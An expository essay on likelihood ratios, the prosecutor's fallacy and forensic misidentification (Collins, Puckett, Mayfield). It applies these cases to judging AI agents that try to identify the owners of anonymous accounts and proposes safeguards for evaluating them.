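Suppose an anonymous account belongs to one of 10 million people, all equally likely to own it before we look at the evidence. One of them matches the account with a likelihood ratio of one million. The prior odds for that person are 1 to 9,999,999, so the posterior odds are about 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. Counting people gives the same result, because about ten strangers in a pool this size will match along with the owner, which gives each match about a 1 in 11 chance of being the owner.

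The *prosecutor's fallacy* is to reason that because only one stranger in a million would match, a person who matches has only a one-in-a-million chance of being innocent. In the example, the actual chance is 91%. The fallacy confuses P(E | H₂), the probability that an innocent person would match, with P(H₂ | E), the probability that a matching person is innocent. Forensic scientists also call this transposing the conditional.

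The *defence fallacy* is to conclude that a match is worthless because about ten other people would also match. The 9% is correct, but the match has raised the probability from one in 10 million to one in 11, and other evidence can raise it further. If a leaked document shows that the owner must be one of 100 hospital employees, the prior odds become 1 to 99, and the same ratio gives a probability of 99.99%. This only works if the job was not among the details that produced the ratio, since otherwise the same clue would count twice. An evaluator who calls a system harmless because 91% of its names are wrong makes a similar mistake, since the system is still very useful to somebody who can check eleven people by other means.

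### What a search result is worth

In a search, the evidence is that the system named a particular candidate, say Anna. If Anna owns the account, the system names her with probability TPR (its recall). If the owner is not in the pool, the system names someone with probability FPIR, so it names Anna with probability FPIR/N if all N candidates are equally likely to be named. The owner could also be another candidate, but this possibility adds little when matches are rare. The likelihood ratio is therefore roughly TPR × N/FPIR.

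The forum system had 1,000 candidates, a recall of 75% and an FPIR of 10%, which gives a ratio of 7,500. If one query in 100 has a match, Anna's prior odds are about π/N, or 1 to 100,000. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 7.5 to 100, a probability of 7%. The precision formula gave the same figure, because N cancels out:

**posterior odds ≈ (π/N) × (TPR × N/FPIR) = π × TPR/FPIR**

The two methods agree exactly once wrong matches are included. The chance that the system names Anna when she is not the owner is then

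**[(1 − π) × FPIR + π × wrong-match rate] / (N − π)**

At the forum's original base rate of 60%, this is 0.009% and the likelihood ratio is about 8,300. Multiplying Anna's prior odds of 0.6 to 999.4 by this ratio gives posterior odds of 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%. This matches the original table, where 45 of the 54 names were right.

Because N cancels out, a very large ratio can reflect nothing more than a very large pool. With 10 million candidates and the same error rates, the ratio would be 75 million, but at a base rate of 1% only 7% of the names would be right. The FPIR would probably rise with the pool, making the names even less reliable. A developer could truthfully say that the system is 75 million times more likely to name somebody who owns the account than somebody who does not, and most readers would think this means the system is almost never wrong.

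The calculation also assumes that the system is equally likely to wrongly name any candidate. If Anna resembles the real owner so closely that the system wrongly names her 50 times as often as the average candidate, her likelihood ratio in the pool of 1,000 drops from 7,500 to 150. With the same prior odds of 1 to 100,000, the probability that she owns the account is 0.15%.

### The couple in the yellow car

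In June 1964, somebody pushed a woman to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. Witnesses described a white woman with blonde hair. One of them said she wore a ponytail and left in a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, a married couple who roughly fitted the description, but the victim could not identify Janet and had never seen Malcolm.

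The prosecutor called a mathematics instructor, who explained the *product rule*. The probability that several independent events all happen is the product of their separate probabilities, so the chance of rolling two sixes is 1/6 × 1/6, or 1 in 36. The prosecutor then proposed probabilities for six features of the couple, including 1 in 10 for a partly yellow car, 1 in 4 for a moustache and 1 in 10 for a ponytail. Their product was 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor told the jury that the true figure was more like one in a billion, and the jury convicted both defendants.

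In *People v. Collins* (1968), the Supreme Court of California reversed Malcolm's conviction. (Janet had not appealed.) The court pointed out that the prosecution had no evidence for any of the six numbers. The instructor had even testified that he could not give a probability for a yellow car.

The court also objected that the features were not independent. Most men with beards also have moustaches, so multiplying 1 in 10 for the beard by 1 in 4 for the moustache makes the combination look rarer than it is. If every bearded man has a moustache, the probability of having both is 1 in 10, not 1 in 40. That correction alone would change the overall figure from 1 in 12 million to 1 in 3 million.

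Even a correct figure of 1 in 12 million would not have meant a 1-in-12-million chance that the Collinses were innocent. In an appendix, the court calculated how likely it was that a second couple fitted the description, given that at least one did. With p for the probability that a random couple fits and N for the number of couples, the answer is

**[1 − (1 − p)^N − N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1)] / [1 − (1 − p)^N]**

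With 12 million couples, the chance of a second matching couple is about 42%. This result depends heavily on the number of couples, which the court admitted nobody could determine. With 3 million couples, the chance would be 12%. With 12 million couples and the corrected figure of 1 in 3 million, it would be 93%.

A language model can make the prosecutor's mistake when it supports a name by saying that several details are unlikely to coincide. Suppose an anonymous writer is a French-speaking particle physicist in Geneva, and a profile in a pool of one million has all three features. If one profile in 2,000 belongs to a particle physicist, one in 1,000 to somebody in Geneva and one in 20 to a French speaker, multiplying these frequencies gives 1 in 40 million. This wrongly makes a coincidence look almost impossible, because Geneva has a huge particle physics laboratory and the features often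 occur together. If a quarter of the physicists in the pool live there and half of those speak French, the true figure is 1 in 16,000, and about 62 profiles in the pool fit.

The court's warning about unreliable witnesses also applies here. Even a rare combination of details points to the right person only if the details are true. The robber might have worn a false beard, and the anonymous writer might have invented the detail about Geneva.

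### Turning scores into ratios

Dependent clues also distort the scores of software that compares writing styles. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) describes LambdaG, a method for judging whether the author of some known texts also wrote a disputed one. It replaces words that reveal the topic with their part of speech, so that "the cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N". Then it builds a statistical model of the known author's grammar and a set of similar models from other people's sentences. For each word in the disputed text, it calculates how many times more probable the word is under the author's model than under the others, and takes the logarithm. The score is the sum of these logarithms.

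LambdaG adds logarithms, which is the same as multiplying ratios, so it applies the product rule to every word. An author's favourite phrase therefore counts in full each time it appears, even though the tenth use adds little information to the first. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) explains that this can badly overstate the evidence. On the paper's scale, a score of 4 should mean a likelihood ratio of 10,000. Many raw scores lie between 50 and 100, and the highest is above 3,300. A true score of 50 would mean a ratio of 1 followed by 50 zeros, enough to single out one person from everybody who has ever lived.

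An impostor could exploit the same weakness by repeating a known habit of the person they are imitating. Barlow and colleagues give the example of Jamie Starbuck, who wrote messages in the name of his wife, Debbie. He had noticed that she liked semicolons and used even more of them than she did. LambdaG would count each semicolon as further evidence that Debbie was the author.

*Calibration* converts such scores into ratios that mean what they appear to mean. To calibrate a text comparison method, researchers run it on pairs of texts whose authorship they know and fit a line:

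**log likelihood ratio = α + β × score**

The slope β shrinks inflated scores, and α shifts them up or down. Analysts usually fit both by logistic regression, giving same-author and different-author pairs equal total weight so that the result is a likelihood ratio and not posterior odds.

A likelihood ratio depends on the pairs used to calculate it, so a tester who wants ratios for search results should take the different-author pairs from the wrong candidates that the search ranks highest, not from randomly paired authors.

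Researchers often check the ratios with the *log-likelihood-ratio cost*, or Cllr:

**Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs]**

A perfect system scores 0. A system that always gives a ratio of 1 provides no information and scores 1. The penalty for a misleading ratio grows with its size, so a ratio of 100 for two different authors receives a penalty of 6.7, compared with 1.6 for a ratio of 2.

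Suppose a system judges 95% of pairs correctly, both when the authors are the same and when they differ. If it gives a likelihood ratio of 19 when it favours a match and 1/19 when it does not, it is perfectly calibrated, because 95 divided by 5 is 19. Its Cllr is then 0.29. If the same judgements come with ratios of 1,000 and 1/1,000, the Cllr rises to 0.50. With ratios of a million and one millionth, the Cllr is practically 1, which is the score of a system that provides no information.

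The 0.29 reflects imperfect discrimination, and anything above it reflects poor calibration. Van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, could not establish what counts as a good Cllr, so they recommend public benchmark datasets. They reviewed 136 publications on automated systems, 80 of which reported Cllr, and the values varied widely even within one field, from 0.0002 to 0.98 in speaker recognition. Cllr also gives equal weight to errors in both directions, which may not suit a test concerned mainly with false accusations.

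Authorship results vary a lot too. Raw LambdaG scores had a Cllr above 1 in all twelve text collections of the original study, so taking them at face value was worse than ignoring them. Barlow and colleagues calibrated the scores with logistic regression and got Cllr values from 0.22 for chat logs to 0.89 for academic papers. Calibration can fail when there is too little data. In some of their email tests, with only 40 pairs for calibration, the Cllr was still above 1.

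Barlow and colleagues therefore tried to correct the scores without any calibration data. Their better method multiplies the score by the share of the disputed text made up of words that occur only once, which reduces the credit for repetition. It did at least as well as logistic regression in about 45% of tests across 15 collections. They have no mathematical proof of why it works, and they tested it only on English.

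A language model's stated confidence needs different treatment because it already resembles a posterior probability. Suppose half the queries in a test have a match, and names given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, which is odds of 4:1. If only one query in 100 has a match, the prior odds fall from 1:1 to 1:99 and the posterior odds fall to 4:99, or a probability of about 4%. This ignores cases where a match exists but the model gives the wrong name. A user told that the model is "80% confident" cannot make this correction without knowing the test's base rate.

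### Should experts give courts a ratio?

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) recommends likelihood ratios for every forensic discipline. Under its *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015), experts assess their findings against at least two competing accounts, usually those of the prosecution and the defence. If they cannot formulate an alternative, they must state that they are not assessing the strength of the evidence. They report how probable the findings are under each account and do not assign probabilities to the accounts themselves, which rules out the prosecutor's fallacy.

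Under the guideline, experts should also consider possible findings before the examination, and if they already know the result, a colleague who has not seen it could make the assessment. Researchers who check a model's matches by hand could take the same precaution, since anyone who has seen the candidate's profile may notice mainly the details that fit.

The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes plans to introduce this approach in nearly sixty laboratories. The institute had used it since 2010. In North America, a working group of DNA experts issued the *SWGDAM Guidelines for Reporting Likelihood Ratios* (2025).

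The ENFSI guideline allows experts to report a number or a verbal equivalent. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, give a scale adapted from that guideline. The table shows what the lowest ratio in each category implies when all candidates are equally likely at the start.

| Support for a match | Lowest ratio | 100 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 10 million candidates |
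|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2 | 2% | 0.02% | 0.00002% |
| Moderate | 10 | 9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Moderately strong | 100 | 50% | 1% | 0.001% |
| Strong | 1,000 | 91% | 9% | 0.01% |
| Very strong | 10,000 | 99% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Extremely strong | 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99% | 9% |

The search that named Anna had a likelihood ratio of 7,500. That counts as strong support, but 93% of the names it returned were wrong.

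Lund and Iyer, two statisticians at NIST, challenged the European approach in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017). They argue that Bayes' rule describes how one person should update their beliefs using their own prior odds and likelihood ratio, and that it does not justify a juror multiplying their prior odds by an expert's ratio.

Their objection matters in practice because the denominator of the ratio depends on who else might be the source. Suppose a leaked text fits an accused employee perfectly, and would fit one stranger in 10,000 and one close colleague in ten equally well. An expert who considers only strangers reports a ratio of 10,000. A juror might think that if the accused is innocent, there is a 5% chance that a close colleague wrote the text and a 95% chance that a stranger did. For that juror, the probability of the evidence if the accused is innocent is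 5% × 1/10 + 95% × 1/10,000, or about 0.5%, so the ratio is only about 196, even though both calculations are arithmetically correct.

Lund and Iyer accept the ratio as one possible tool, but want experts to show how much it changes under different reasonable assumptions. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific* (2024) likewise argues that Bayesian reasoning does not require experts to state their opinions as ratios. It adds that a summary of validation tests can hide the number of tests, their conditions, and their results.

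The defenders replied that Lund and Iyer had misrepresented their position. Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) write in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”* that nobody wants jurors to adopt an expert's ratio automatically. The expert explains the ratio, the lawyers question it, and the jurors accept, reject or modify it. Morrison agrees that a mismatch between the expert's population and the jury's can mislead, but argues that experts should solve this by stating which population they used. He thinks jurors are justified in relying on a ratio only if tests under similar conditions show that the system performs well.

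The statistician I. J. Good argued for the ratio without relying on decision theory. If an irrelevant fact, such as a fair coin landing heads, is added to the evidence, both P(E | H₁) and P(E | H₂) halve, but the value of the evidence should stay the same. If that value depends only on these two probabilities, it must therefore depend only on their ratio. This is a good reason to use ratios, but it does not settle which probabilities to put into them.

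Defenders of the likelihood ratio disagree about whether it has a true value. Gittelson and colleagues hold that it does not, because a ratio describes a state of knowledge. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* argues that the expert is estimating a true but unknown value from samples and should report how precise the estimate is. The second approach is easier to apply to tests of AI systems, because testers can count errors and calculate a confidence interval. But the interval covers only sampling error, not the possibility that the tester chose the wrong population.

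### How lay readers understand ratios

Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers that tested how people without forensic training, and some criminal justice professionals, respond to likelihood ratios. Many of the experiments asked people for their odds before and after seeing the evidence. Dividing the odds after by the odds before gives the *effective likelihood ratio*, the ratio implied by the person's answers. If someone's odds move from 1:4 to 2:1, their effective likelihood ratio is 8.

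People who saw a likelihood ratio of one million often responded as if it were below ten. Verbal descriptions and random match probabilities produced similar results. In one experiment, people reacted about equally to ratios of 5 and 55. They reacted more strongly to 550, 5,500 and 550,000, but about equally to all three. The reviewers suspect that people mostly distinguish between small and large numbers, with the boundary somewhere between 100 and 450.

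Some of this caution may be reasonable. If there is a 1% chance that a laboratory would report a match by mistake, the ratio for a reported match cannot exceed 100, however rare the DNA profile is. People also gave less weight to footwear marks than to DNA when both came with the same ratio. The reviewers call a response "orthodox" when the effective ratio is close to the presented one, so a juror who sensibly discounts an expert's number counts as unorthodox. That is hard to reconcile with the defenders' assurance that jurors are free to modify the ratio, and it makes Lund and Iyer's objection stronger than the term "straw man" suggests.

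People also sometimes mistakenly treat weak evidence for a hypothesis as evidence against it. In one study, 64% of those who read that the evidence gave "weak or limited" support made this mistake, compared with 13% of those who saw a number instead.

Estimates of how many people commit the prosecutor's fallacy depend on how researchers test for it. In one experiment, 17% of people gave posterior odds consistent with the fallacy, compared with 13% of those who first heard an explanation of likelihood ratios. In another, 86% of people who had seen a numerical ratio accepted at least one of two fallacious statements about it. Morrison and colleagues warn that those people may have agreed because the wording resembled what they had just read.

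The review found no clearly best format. Even a chart for converting prior probabilities into posterior ones, much like the table above, did not reduce the fallacy in the experiment that measured it. The fallacy rate was 9% with the chart and 8% without.

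## What a match means after a search through many people

Police can get a DNA match by testing someone they already suspect or, if they have no suspect, by searching a database for the crime-scene profile. American lawyers call the second kind of match a cold hit. Statisticians have argued since the 1990s about whether a cold hit is weaker evidence than a match with an existing suspect. The same argument applies to an AI agent that identifies the person behind an anonymous account, because it has usually searched through many people without starting from a suspect.

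### The prosecution of John Puckett

In December 1972, somebody murdered Diana Sylvester, a nurse, in her San Francisco apartment. Police reopened the case in 2003 and found a badly degraded DNA sample. According to Washington Monthly's *DNA's Dirty Little Secret* (2010), the laboratory could read only five and a half of the usual thirteen markers, the places in the DNA that analysts compare. It added inconclusive readings from two more markers to reach California's minimum for a search. The state's database held profiles of 338,000 sex offenders and violent criminals, and the search returned one name, John Puckett. No other physical evidence linked him to the murder.

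The jury heard that the random match probability was 1 in 1.1 million. Puckett's lawyers wanted it to hear a second figure, one in three, for the chance that the search would return at least one innocent person if the murderer was not in the database. Dividing the 338,000 profiles by 1.1 million gives 31%, and the exact formula for coincidental matches gives 26%, so "one in three" is a little high. The figure also counts matches that would not have led to a trial, such as a match with somebody who was a child in 1972.

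The judge excluded the figure and barred the defence from mentioning that police had found Puckett through a database. When the jurors asked how he had become a suspect, the judge told them not to speculate. Humes (2009) reports in *Guilt by the Numbers* that the judge had second thoughts during the deliberations and asked both sides to agree on a statement about the alternative estimate, but they could not settle the wording. The jury convicted Puckett. One juror later told the *Los Angeles Times* that the one-in-three figure would have changed "a lot of things".

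That juror might have misunderstood the one-in-three figure, as many people do. Washington Monthly calls it "the actual chance of a false match", which sounds like the probability that Puckett was innocent. But the calculation assumes that the murderer is not in the database, so it cannot show how likely that is.

### The case for discounting a cold hit

The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, twice proposed ways to allow for the search. In 1992 it recommended that laboratories find a suspect with one set of markers, test the match on different markers, and give the court only the figures for the new ones. A second committee worried in 1996 that a small sample might not contain enough markers for both steps. It proposed using all the markers and multiplying the random match probability p by the number of profiles searched, N:

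**database match probability ≈ N × p**

The National Academies' *Statistical Issues*, a chapter of the 1996 report, justifies this with an analogy to coin tosses. If someone tosses 20 coins once and they all land heads, the coins are probably biased, because fair coins would do this only about one time in a million. But if the person repeats the experiment often enough, even fair coins will eventually give 20 heads. Searching a database is like repeating the experiment, because each profile is another chance for a coincidental match.

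The statistician Stockmarr rejected the coin argument but defended the same correction in 1999 with a likelihood ratio. Before the search, police have no reason to form a hypothesis about the person who later matches. They can only ask whether the source of the DNA is somewhere in the database. If it is, the search will return exactly one name as long as none of the other N − 1 people match by coincidence, which has a probability of (1 − p)^(N−1). If it is not, exactly one of the N people must match by coincidence, which has a probability of N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1). Dividing the first probability by the second gives

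**likelihood ratio = 1 / (N × p)**

The larger the database, the weaker the evidence.

### The case for a small bonus

Balding and Donnelly (1996) argue in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified* that searching a database makes the DNA evidence slightly stronger. A court has to decide whether one particular person left the DNA, and the evidence is that this person matches and the others in the database do not. Any of those others might have been the source, so excluding them makes it slightly more likely that the suspect was the source.

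The law review article *DNA Database Searches* (1999) gives a simplified formula. If M people outside the database could also have left the DNA, and everybody inside and outside it is equally likely to have done so, then

**likelihood ratio = (1/p) × [1 + (N − 1)/M]**

Without a search, N is 1 and the ratio is 1/p, as for an ordinary suspect. If the database includes everybody who could be the source, M is zero and the ratio is infinite, because a single match in a database of the whole world would identify the source, laboratory mistakes aside. Multiplying p by the size of that database would make the same match worthless. Balding and Donnelly also imagine a defence lawyer whose client became a suspect in the ordinary way. If a search weakened the evidence, the lawyer could demand one and, when it found nobody else, claim that the case against the client had collapsed.

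*DNA Database Searches* also answers the original coin analogy, which leaves out the fact that somebody must have left the DNA. Suppose somebody drops one biased coin into a piggy bank, and a tester takes out a handful and tosses each coin 20 times. If one coin lands heads every time and the others land heads about half the time, that coin is probably the biased one, and the results for the others only strengthen that conclusion.

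A cold hit is still less convincing than a match with an existing suspect. Balding and Donnelly accept that the overall case may be much weaker, because there may be no other evidence, which makes the prior odds very low. Dawid (2008), in *Statistics and the Law*, gives the example of Denis Adams, an English defendant against whom the prosecution had only a DNA match. With about 200,000 men who could have committed the crime and a likelihood ratio of 2 million, the probability of guilt was 91%. But the victim had failed to pick Adams out, and his girlfriend gave him an alibi. Including that evidence, with illustrative values, lowered the probability to 35%.

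### Two likelihood ratios and one conclusion

*The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy* points out that the two camps reach opposite conclusions even though both use likelihood ratios. They can do so because they use the ratios to answer different questions, as Puckett's case shows.

At the trial, the prosecutor estimated that about nine million men lived in California in 1972. Suppose that each was equally likely to be the source and that everybody in the database was among them. (Some of the offenders were too young, but this hardly affects the result.) Then N is 338,000 and M is 8,662,000.

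| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How rare is the profile? | p | 1 in 1.1 million |
| If the source is not in the database, how likely is a coincidental hit? | N × p | 31% (exactly 26%) |
| How strongly does the hit suggest that the source is in the database? | 1/(N × p) | Likelihood ratio of 3.25 |
| How strongly does it suggest that Puckett is the source? | (1/p) × [1 + (N − 1)/M] | Likelihood ratio of 1.14 million |

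One ratio is about 350,000 times as large as the other, but its prior odds are smaller by the same factor, so both give the same result. The odds that the source is in the database start at 338,000 to 8,662,000, or about 1 to 26, and multiplying them by 3.25 gives about 1 to 8. The odds that Puckett is the source start at 1 to 8,999,999, and multiplying them by 1.14 million also gives about 1 to 8, a probability of 11%. Counting people gives the same answer because about eight men outside the database should match by coincidence, which makes Puckett one of about nine matching men.

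The prosecutor made this count in front of the jury, arguing that only eight or nine men in California could have left the DNA and that Puckett was one of them. He apparently did not notice that this gave Puckett about a one-in-nine chance of being the source. The other evidence would have to multiply the odds by about 150 to raise that probability from 11% to 95%.

The most damaging evidence apart from the match was Puckett's record, since three women he had attacked in the 1970s testified. Such a record does make a man more likely to be the source than the average Californian. But the database contained only sex offenders and violent criminals, so a coincidental match would also have been to someone with a record. The record can justify higher prior odds for people in the database, but using it again to confirm the match would count it twice. The exception is any detail that sets Puckett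 apart from the other offenders, such as a method of attack similar to the one in this case.

Courts have generally let prosecutors use the random match probability. In *People v. Nelson*, decided a few months after Puckett's trial, the California Supreme Court reasoned that the case concerned the defendant, not the database, and that the rarity of the profile remained relevant. It left open whether jurors could also be told the database figure. The choice made no practical difference to Nelson, because his profile matched at 15 markers and the random match probability was 1 in 930 sextillion. Multiplying that by the 184,000 profiles in the database still gives about 1 in 5 quintillion. The choice does matter for weak matches like Puckett's, and the details in an anonymous account are often weaker evidence than his DNA match.

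### The Arizona matches

In 2001, an employee of Arizona's crime laboratory described comparing the state's DNA profiles with one another. The database later held 65,000 profiles, and results subpoenaed by Puckett's lawyer showed that 122 pairs of people shared nine of the thirteen markers. This seemed impossible, because the chance of two people sharing that many was supposed to be about 1 in 750 million. Washington Monthly presents the matches as a sign that coincidental hits may be even more common than the database match probability suggests.

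The result is much less surprising once one counts the comparisons. Searching this database for one suspect takes 65,000 comparisons, but comparing everyone with everyone else takes 65,000 × 64,999 / 2, or about 2.1 billion. Humes compares this to the birthday problem, in which a group of just 23 people has a better than even chance of including two who share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs.

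A pair could also match at any nine of the thirteen markers, and there are 715 ways to choose nine, but in a criminal case the crime-scene sample determines which markers the laboratory can compare. The chance that two people match at all thirteen is often about one in a quadrillion, which is roughly 1 in 14 for each marker. At that rate, 2.1 billion pairs would produce about 50 matches at nine or more markers. The number would be higher because relatives share many markers and because some markers are much less distinctive than others.

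Results from other states support this explanation. Illinois had 233,000 profiles, or 27 billion pairs, and found 903 pairs that matched at nine or more markers. Maryland had fewer than 30,000 profiles and found 32 such pairs, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. The rates are about 6 matches per 100 million pairs in Arizona, 3 in Illinois and at least 7 in Maryland. Three of the Maryland pairs matched at all thirteen markers, so each was probably two close relatives or one person enrolled twice.

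The matches therefore do not show that the official rarity figures were badly wrong. But researchers could have checked those figures much better with full access to the databases, and the FBI resisted such searches. In a 2009 letter to *Science*, dozens of scientists asked the FBI to change this policy.

### When an AI agent does the searching

Every formula in this debate requires the number of people searched, and an agent on the open web usually doesn't have one. It enters a few clues into a search engine and gets back perhaps ten pages out of billions. The extra weight Balding and Donnelly give a match comes from the people the search compared and excluded. An agent has excluded only the few candidates it examined, and someone whose page ranked eleventh may fit the clues just as well as the person the agent named.

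Stopping early causes the same problem, because if an agent stops at the first person who fits, its search doesn't show how many others would have fitted. In Nelson's case, it was unclear whether the search had covered the whole database or stopped at the first match, and the California Supreme Court noted that this might affect Balding and Donnelly's method.

If an agent examines and rejects six candidates before settling on a seventh, and reports only the seventh, the user cannot tell how many chances it had to find a coincidental match or how closely the other six fitted. A tester can recover some of this information by saving every search and every rejected candidate, but still cannot tell from those records how many people the search engine left out.

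Agents can also accept a partial match on any combination of facts, the same freedom that produced so many matches in Arizona. An agent might collect thirteen facts about an account's owner and accept a candidate who fits nine of them, explaining the other four away as jokes or outdated information. If it did not decide in advance which facts had to match, a candidate could qualify on any of 715 possible sets of nine.

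### Counting the same clues twice

An agent's final check can make a match look much stronger than it is. Suppose an anonymous account belongs to one of a million people, and its owner is a vet who restores pianos and grew up in Lima. One in 100,000 of the other people also fits all three details, so the pool contains about ten other matches. The agent searches for a piano-restoring vet from Lima and finds Maria. The prior odds that she owns the account were about 1 to a million, and the likelihood ratio for the three details is 100,000, so the probability that she owns it is about 9%.

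The agent then checks the match by comparing Maria's page with the account, and reports that the profession, hobby and home city all agree. They had to agree, because the agent used them to find her. The check would have given the same result for any of the other ten, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability remains 9%. A user who mistakes the check for new evidence multiplies the odds by 100,000 again and gets a probability of 99.99%.

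Police made a similar check on Puckett. They took a new DNA sample from him, found that it matched his profile in the database, and arrested him. This ruled out a mix-up in the database but not a coincidental match with the crime-scene sample, because Puckett's DNA would have been the same whether or not he was the murderer. That sample was too degraded to provide more markers, and testing had used it up.

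Running the search again, as Wen and Li did, has the same weakness. If the clues fit Maria better than they fit the real owner, the agent may find her every time.

### What would count as independent confirmation

Independent confirmation has to come from evidence that the agent did not use to find the candidate and that could have turned out differently. Suppose the account's owner complained about being stuck at an airport on 3 March, and Maria's public calendar shows that she was travelling that day. The chance of a calendar showing this might be 80% for the account's owner and 4% for another piano-restoring vet from Lima. The likelihood ratio is then 20, which raises the probability that Maria owns the account from 9% to about 67%. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise it to about 98%.

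A new detail should be judged by how common it is among people who fit the original clues, not among the general population. Maria's membership of a veterinary association adds little evidence because many of the other vets will be members too, even though few people overall are.

The National Research Council's 1992 rule had the same aim. It required a laboratory to confirm a match with markers that the search had not used, but it also kept the original markers out of court, which Balding and Donnelly considered needlessly cautious. Dawid criticises a similar proposal in the case of Sally Clark, an English mother accused of killing her two baby sons. An epidemiologist had argued that the statistics should leave out the first death because it had already drawn attention to her. Dawid replies that under such a rule, courts could never convict anybody if the only evidence was what had led to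 the arrest. The clues that led to Maria should likewise count once. They narrow a million people down to about eleven, and the calendar then helps to choose among them.

A tester could make the confirmation independent by dividing an account's posts before the search begins. The agent would use one half to find a candidate, and a separate checker would compare the other half with that candidate and several look-alikes, without knowing which one the agent had chosen. This matters because, as *DNA Database Searches* warns, a match can influence the evidence that people find afterwards. For example, a witness may recognise a man partly because the police have already identified him as the suspect.

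Dividing the posts has the same drawback that the 1996 committee saw in dividing the markers. If an account contains only three distinctive details, the search may need all of them, leaving none to check the result.

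## What wrongful identifications teach

Police forces and crime laboratories have misidentified people for decades. Inquiries and lawsuits have traced some of these mistakes to a particular step, such as the search, the comparison or the check by a colleague. An AI agent trying to identify the owner of an anonymous account follows much the same steps.

### The Madrid fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked for help through Interpol. The FBI searched its databases for one of the prints, and the computer returned 20 candidates. An examiner compared them with the print and concluded that it came from Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match and a unit chief agreed, according to the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

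In April, the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative. The FBI laboratory said it was "absolutely confident" in its match before finding out why the Spanish disagreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May, and he spent two weeks in custody. A court-appointed expert agreed with the match. The Spanish police then identified the print as belonging to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian, and the FBI withdrew its identification.

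*Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes*, a chapter of a 2006 DOJ report, concludes that the search worked as intended. It returned the prints that most resembled the one from Madrid, and in databases covering more than 47 million people, those are the prints most likely to confuse an examiner. Examiners compare fingerprints mainly by *points*, the places where a ridge ends or splits. Ten of the points that linked the Madrid print to Mayfield later also linked it to Daoud. The investigators found no systematic study of how rare this is, but the most similar prints from different people in the literature had shared only eight or nine points.

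A fingerprint examiner told the investigators that he had come across 25 to 30 wrong identifications in his 14 years on a certification board. All but one had begun with a computer search. This is consistent with larger candidate pools producing more false matches, but it doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many correct identifications also began with a computer search.

### How ten points became fifteen

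The two prints did look alike, but the examiner exaggerated the resemblance. Before the search, he had marked seven points on the Madrid print. After seeing Mayfield's fingerprint, he changed the type of four of them and the position of a fifth, each time making the Madrid print look more like Mayfield's. Daoud's fingerprint later showed that four of the five readings he changed had been right.

The examiner also found five extra points in blurred areas, for a total of 15. None of the five exists on Daoud's finger. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General calls this circular reasoning, because the examiner used Mayfield's print to decide what the Madrid print showed and then counted the agreement as evidence. The extra points also took the match past a safeguard, since a supervisor had to approve any identification based on fewer than 12. (It might not have helped, because the supervisor would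 probably have been the unit chief who agreed with the match anyway.)

The examiners did the same with even smaller details, such as pores and the edges of ridges, counting those that agreed with Mayfield's print and dismissing the rest as distortion. The unit chief had found one pair of tiny dots "very persuasive", but the dots were missing from another print of the same finger made the same day.

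An agent can easily make this mistake when reading text. Suppose an anonymous writer who owns a Labrador mentions "taking the lab home". An agent that has already settled on a chemist as the author may decide that the phrase refers to work. If it then lists "works in a laboratory" among the matching details, it is counting as evidence something the writer never said.

Since the Mayfield case, the FBI has required its examiners to finish and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before they look at any known print, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). An AI evaluator could likewise make an agent record its clues and how it interprets them before it searches, so that any later change would be visible.

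### Four experts who agreed

Four experienced examiners all got Mayfield's print wrong. Their mistakes weren't independent, because they all compared the same two unusually similar prints and at least some of them knew what the others had concluded. If the mistakes had been independent and each examiner had a 1% chance of error, all four would be wrong only once in 100 million cases.

A panel of outside experts called the second and third examinations "tainted" by this knowledge. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not find enough evidence that the verifier had been biased, because he had declined an interview and left no notes, and colleagues described him as independent-minded. The unit chief, however, admitted that his high regard for the first two examiners had biased his own review. He also said that he had not had to resolve any disagreements between examiners and verifiers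 since 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. This could mean that the first examiners were very careful or that the verifiers caught very few of their errors.

The court's expert did not work for the FBI, which suggests that pressure from colleagues was not the main problem. But he knew the FBI's answer. He later recalled that when he found eight matching points, his "mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

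In *blind verification*, the second examiner does not know what the first one concluded. The FBI laboratory planned to include decoys, which are pairs of prints that do not match. Decoys are necessary because a verifier who receives only proposed matches can guess the expected answer. By 2011, the laboratory used blind verification for the cases with the greatest risk of error, such as those with a single crime-scene print. In ordinary cases, the verifier still received the first examiner's notes and conclusion.

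DNA analysts can also reach different conclusions when they do not know the background of a case. Thompson (2012), in *Forensic DNA Evidence*, describes an experiment with a DNA mixture that had helped convict a man of rape in Georgia. Seventeen analysts examined the results without learning the facts of the case. Twelve excluded the man, four found the evidence inconclusive, and only one agreed with the original analyst, who had known facts that suggested guilt. Bias may not explain the whole difference, though, since the seventeen also disagreed among themselves.

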